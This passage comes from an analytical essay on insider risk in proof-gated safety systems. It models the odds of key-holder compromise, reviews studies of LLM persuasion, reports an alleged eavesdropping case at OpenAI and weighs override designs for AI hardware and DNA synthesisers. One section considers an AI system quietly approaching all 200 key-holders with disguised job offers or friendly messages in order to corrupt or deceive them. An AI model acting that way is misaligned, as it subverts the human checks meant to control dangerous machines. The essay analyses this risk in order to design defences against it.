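The formula assumes key-holders are compromised at random, but attackers choose whom to approach. Suppose ten of the 200 have serious debts and each has an 8.1% chance of being compromised, while the other 190 each have a 0.1% chance. The average is still 0.5%, and the chance that at least one of the 200 is compromised barely changes, at 64%. But the ten people in debt account for most of that risk, with a 57% chance that at least one of them is compromised. A recruiter who can identify them can ignore everyone else. The employer could also focus on those ten, for example by offering help with debts or moving them to other work.

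The rate also depends on what the override is worth. Border officers have sold access to their lanes for $10,000–17,000 a vehicle, and an attacker who wanted control of AI chips worth billions could offer far more. Paired approval is especially sensitive to changes in the rate because its risk depends on the square of p. If p rose from 0.5% to 5%, the risk for 100 independent pairs would rise from 0.25% to 22%, nearly 90 times as high.

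Higher stakes could also make people more honest. Someone who would wave through a car full of drugs might refuse any sum to release a virus that could kill their own children. An attacker would then have a strong reason to lie about the order. Binance says hackers tricked its engineers into giving them access in the October 2026 theft. A key-holder could be deceived in the same way.

Finally, the rates come from cases in which human recruiters approached a few people at a time. An AI system could hold long conversations with all 200 key-holders at once. Obviously criminal approaches would be risky for the attacker, because even if each key-holder had only a 5% chance of reporting one, the chance that nobody would is less than 0.01%. Approaches that look like job offers or friendly messages would be much harder to notice.

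### How persuasive AI systems are

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) describes an online quiz with 1,242 participants, some of them quiz takers and some persuaders. Each question had two possible answers, and quiz takers earned money for choosing the correct one. Some quiz takers chatted with a human persuader and others with the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Human persuaders earned money when a quiz taker chose the answer they were promoting, which was wrong about half the time.

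| Answer promoted | Quiz takers followed the AI | Quiz takers followed a human |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| Wrong | 45.7% | 35.4% |
| All questions | 67.5% | 59.9% |

Some quiz takers would have chosen the wrong answer anyway, so the 45.7% overstates how many the AI fooled. The gap of about ten percentage points between the AI and the human persuaders is more informative. Liu and colleagues suggest that the AI may have done better because it wrote with more conviction. Its influence weakened over repeated questions, while the human persuaders' influence did not.

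A broader comparison, *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no overall advantage for AI. The average difference between AI and human persuaders was 0.02 standard deviations, which is close to zero and could easily be due to chance. However, results varied widely between studies. The analysis included models as old as GPT-3 and no studies after May 2025, so the average is weak evidence about the most persuasive current systems. It also included the main quiz experiment, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

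Neither paper tested bribery or blackmail. Of the 12 results that Hölbling and colleagues combined, only the one from the quiz measured what people did. The others measured attitudes or intentions, such as support for a policy. No participant risked a job or prison, and none was threatened. Better arguments may not help much with bribery or blackmail, because a bribe also depends on money and on trust that the briber will pay, and blackmail depends on having damaging information.

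The quiz is more relevant to deception, since the AI got people to act on false information. But the AI's influence may have faded because quiz takers discovered that its advice was unreliable. A recruiter who paid on time, or a fake employer who seemed helpful for months, might not lose influence this way.

If the AI's relative advantage with wrong answers, about 29%, carried over to bribery, the chance that any one key-holder is compromised (p) would rise from 0.5% to about 0.65%, and the chance that at least one of 200 is compromised would rise from 63% to 73%. AI could make a larger difference by finding vulnerable people and approaching far more of them than human recruiters could.

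### The arrest at OpenAI

AI companies' staff would probably help build and maintain proof-gated systems, and these companies face ordinary insider risks too. On 9 October 2026 the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. Prosecutors accuse him of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room in San Francisco. He has pleaded not guilty.

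According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), staff found the recorder around 30 September, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. OpenAI concluded that somebody had installed it about two days earlier. Executives often discussed unpublished research and business plans in the room, which Alfozan was not authorized to enter.

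The conference room had no camera when the recorder was placed there, but cameras elsewhere had filmed the accused engineer nearby about six times that month. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that OpenAI then added a camera, which allegedly filmed him checking behind the television. *OpenAI engineer arrested for allegedly trying to eavesdrop on executive meetings* (Markovic, 2026) reports that security staff also found a second recorder in a bag with his wallet and identity card. Prosecutors cite chatbot questions about building such a recorder, sent from an account associated with his spouse that they link to his own.

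The purpose of the recordings is unclear. Alfozan is charged with intercepting conversations, not with stealing trade secrets or spying for a government. OpenAI fired him but said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed or taken source code, customer data or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model). The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* reports that a judge granted him $1 million bail in November, citing insufficient evidence that he was spying for the Saudi government.

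Prosecutors have asked the court to return him to custody because of his ties to Saudi Arabia, including extensive communications with officials, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*. His trial is due to begin in January 2027, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获准100万美元保释，将戴电子脚镣居家候审* (2026).

If the allegations are true, the recorder bypassed OpenAI's computer security because it captured speech, much as handwritten notes left no download record at the Defense Intelligence Agency. One arrest does not show how common such insiders are at AI companies. Researchers in DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026), *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem*, call for tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information. Such controls might not have helped here, because the accused engineer already lacked permission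 to enter the room.

### Do proofs solve the problem of human weakness?

Tegmark and Omohundro treat human weakness as a reason to leave people as little discretion as possible. They argue that only mathematical proof is absolutely trustworthy, because an adversary can manipulate beliefs and manufacture evidence. They also cite Gödel's completeness theorem, which implies that a statement has a proof if it is true in every possible world that fits the starting assumptions. They reason that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a powerful enough AI may find it.

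A proof covers only what its assumptions describe. If designers left the override out of their description, they might prove that a synthesiser never makes a listed pathogen, but the real machine would still have the override. If they included it, they could prove only that the machine never makes a listed pathogen *unless two key-holders sign*. That theorem could be correct even if there were a 26% chance that two key-holders were corrupt.

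Critics doubt that proofs can guarantee how physical machines behave. Formal verification of the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars ruled out certain bugs but did not prove that the craft would land safely. The critics also think that checking whether a machine matches the one in the proof would take intensive, continuous inspections, with access to the hardware and source code. If they are right, proof-gated systems would need many trusted inspectors, who would be insiders too.

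Omohundro accepts many of the specific criticisms but draws a different conclusion. He replies that engineers do not have to verify every possible system, because they can design new ones that are easy to verify, and he expects AI to make this quick and cheap. He wants to protect software, cryptography and hardware this way, and to make social mechanisms resistant to manipulation. He concedes that the transition could be very difficult and that people might die.

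His reply is more convincing for hardware than for people. A designer can prove that a five-out-of-seven voting rule blocks any change that only four corrupt members support, but not that at most four members will be corrupt, because nobody has a formal model of what people will do for money or under threat. Proof-gating can still help a great deal by reducing the number of decisions that depend on people, which lowers N and leaves fewer people to watch.

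### Shared control of AI hardware

Petrie and Aarne, like Tegmark and Omohundro, would have several parties vote on changes to the rules that AI hardware enforces.

The formula makes such schemes look more reliable than any human institution is. With seven key-holders, a threshold of five and p of 0.5%, the chance that at least five are compromised in a year is about 21 × 0.005⁵, or less than one in ten billion. If there were a 0.1% chance a year that one government could pressure five of the key-holders, that would be about 15 million times more likely than five independent failures.

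For small groups, then, who the key-holders are matters more than exactly how many must sign. Seven people from one company could all receive the same order from its chief executive. Key-holders from rival companies or countries would be harder to corrupt together, especially if they used signing devices from different manufacturers. But rivals might disagree more often, and any three of the seven could block a security patch.

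Tegmark and Omohundro recognise that the common cause could be political. They warn that technical safety work will not be enough if the first company to build superintelligence can capture its national government. If that government had appointed most of the key-holders, the company could win the vote without bribing any of them.

A higher-level contract could also limit what the key-holders may change. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest it might require other contracts to obey local laws or satisfy basic human values. Human values would be extremely hard to write as a formal rule, but a narrower limit might be practical. For example, key-holders could be allowed to add pathogens to a synthesiser's forbidden list but not to remove the most dangerous ones. Then even five corrupt key-holders could not approve an order for those pathogens.

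### Removing the override altogether

A permanent rule protects against corrupt key-holders, but it makes mistakes in the specification permanent. If a synthesiser's list described a dangerous sequence too narrowly, for example, attackers could keep exploiting the gap unless someone could still tighten the rule.

One way to weigh these risks is to compare the expected harm on each side. Keeping an override is better if:

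chance of a serious error × harm if nobody can correct it > chance of misuse × harm from misuse

Suppose there is a 10% chance each year of a serious error in the specification. With the 100 pairs who sometimes recruit each other, the chance that both members of some pair are compromised is 5%. If compromised pairs always misused the override, keeping it would be worthwhile as long as misuse was less than twice as harmful as leaving the error in place. With independent pairs, the chance falls to 0.25% and the threshold rises to 40 times as harmful. Better shared control therefore makes it reasonable to keep overrides for more dangerous actions.

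Whether people should be able to override a limit depends on the action it blocks. Helping someone make a pandemic virus could be thousands of times worse than delaying a research project, so a permanent ban on a few genetic sequences may be justified. Misusing an override on order size would do much less harm, so people should probably be able to change that limit when it is mistaken.

Designers can also separate the power to permit an action from the power to stop one. They could require five signatures to relax a synthesiser's rules but let any one key-holder pause it. A single corrupt key-holder could not release a pathogen, but could still interrupt honest work. If 200 people could each pause every machine, the same formula gives a 63% chance that at least one is compromised. Pauses might therefore need to expire after a day unless more people renew them.

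Key erasure makes this harder because the interruption may be permanent. Tegmark and Omohundro propose giving devices sensors that detect changes in conditions such as temperature, pressure and acceleration, and an insider could deliberately trigger them to disable a device.

Accidents would have the same effect. If 10,000 synthesisers each had a 0.1% chance a year of erasing their keys by mistake, about ten laboratories a year would lose a machine. They would want someone to install new keys, and whoever could do that could also put a working key into a machine that had detected a real attack. The manufacturer could replace erased machines instead of restoring them, which would be safer but more expensive, and trusted staff would have to install the replacements.
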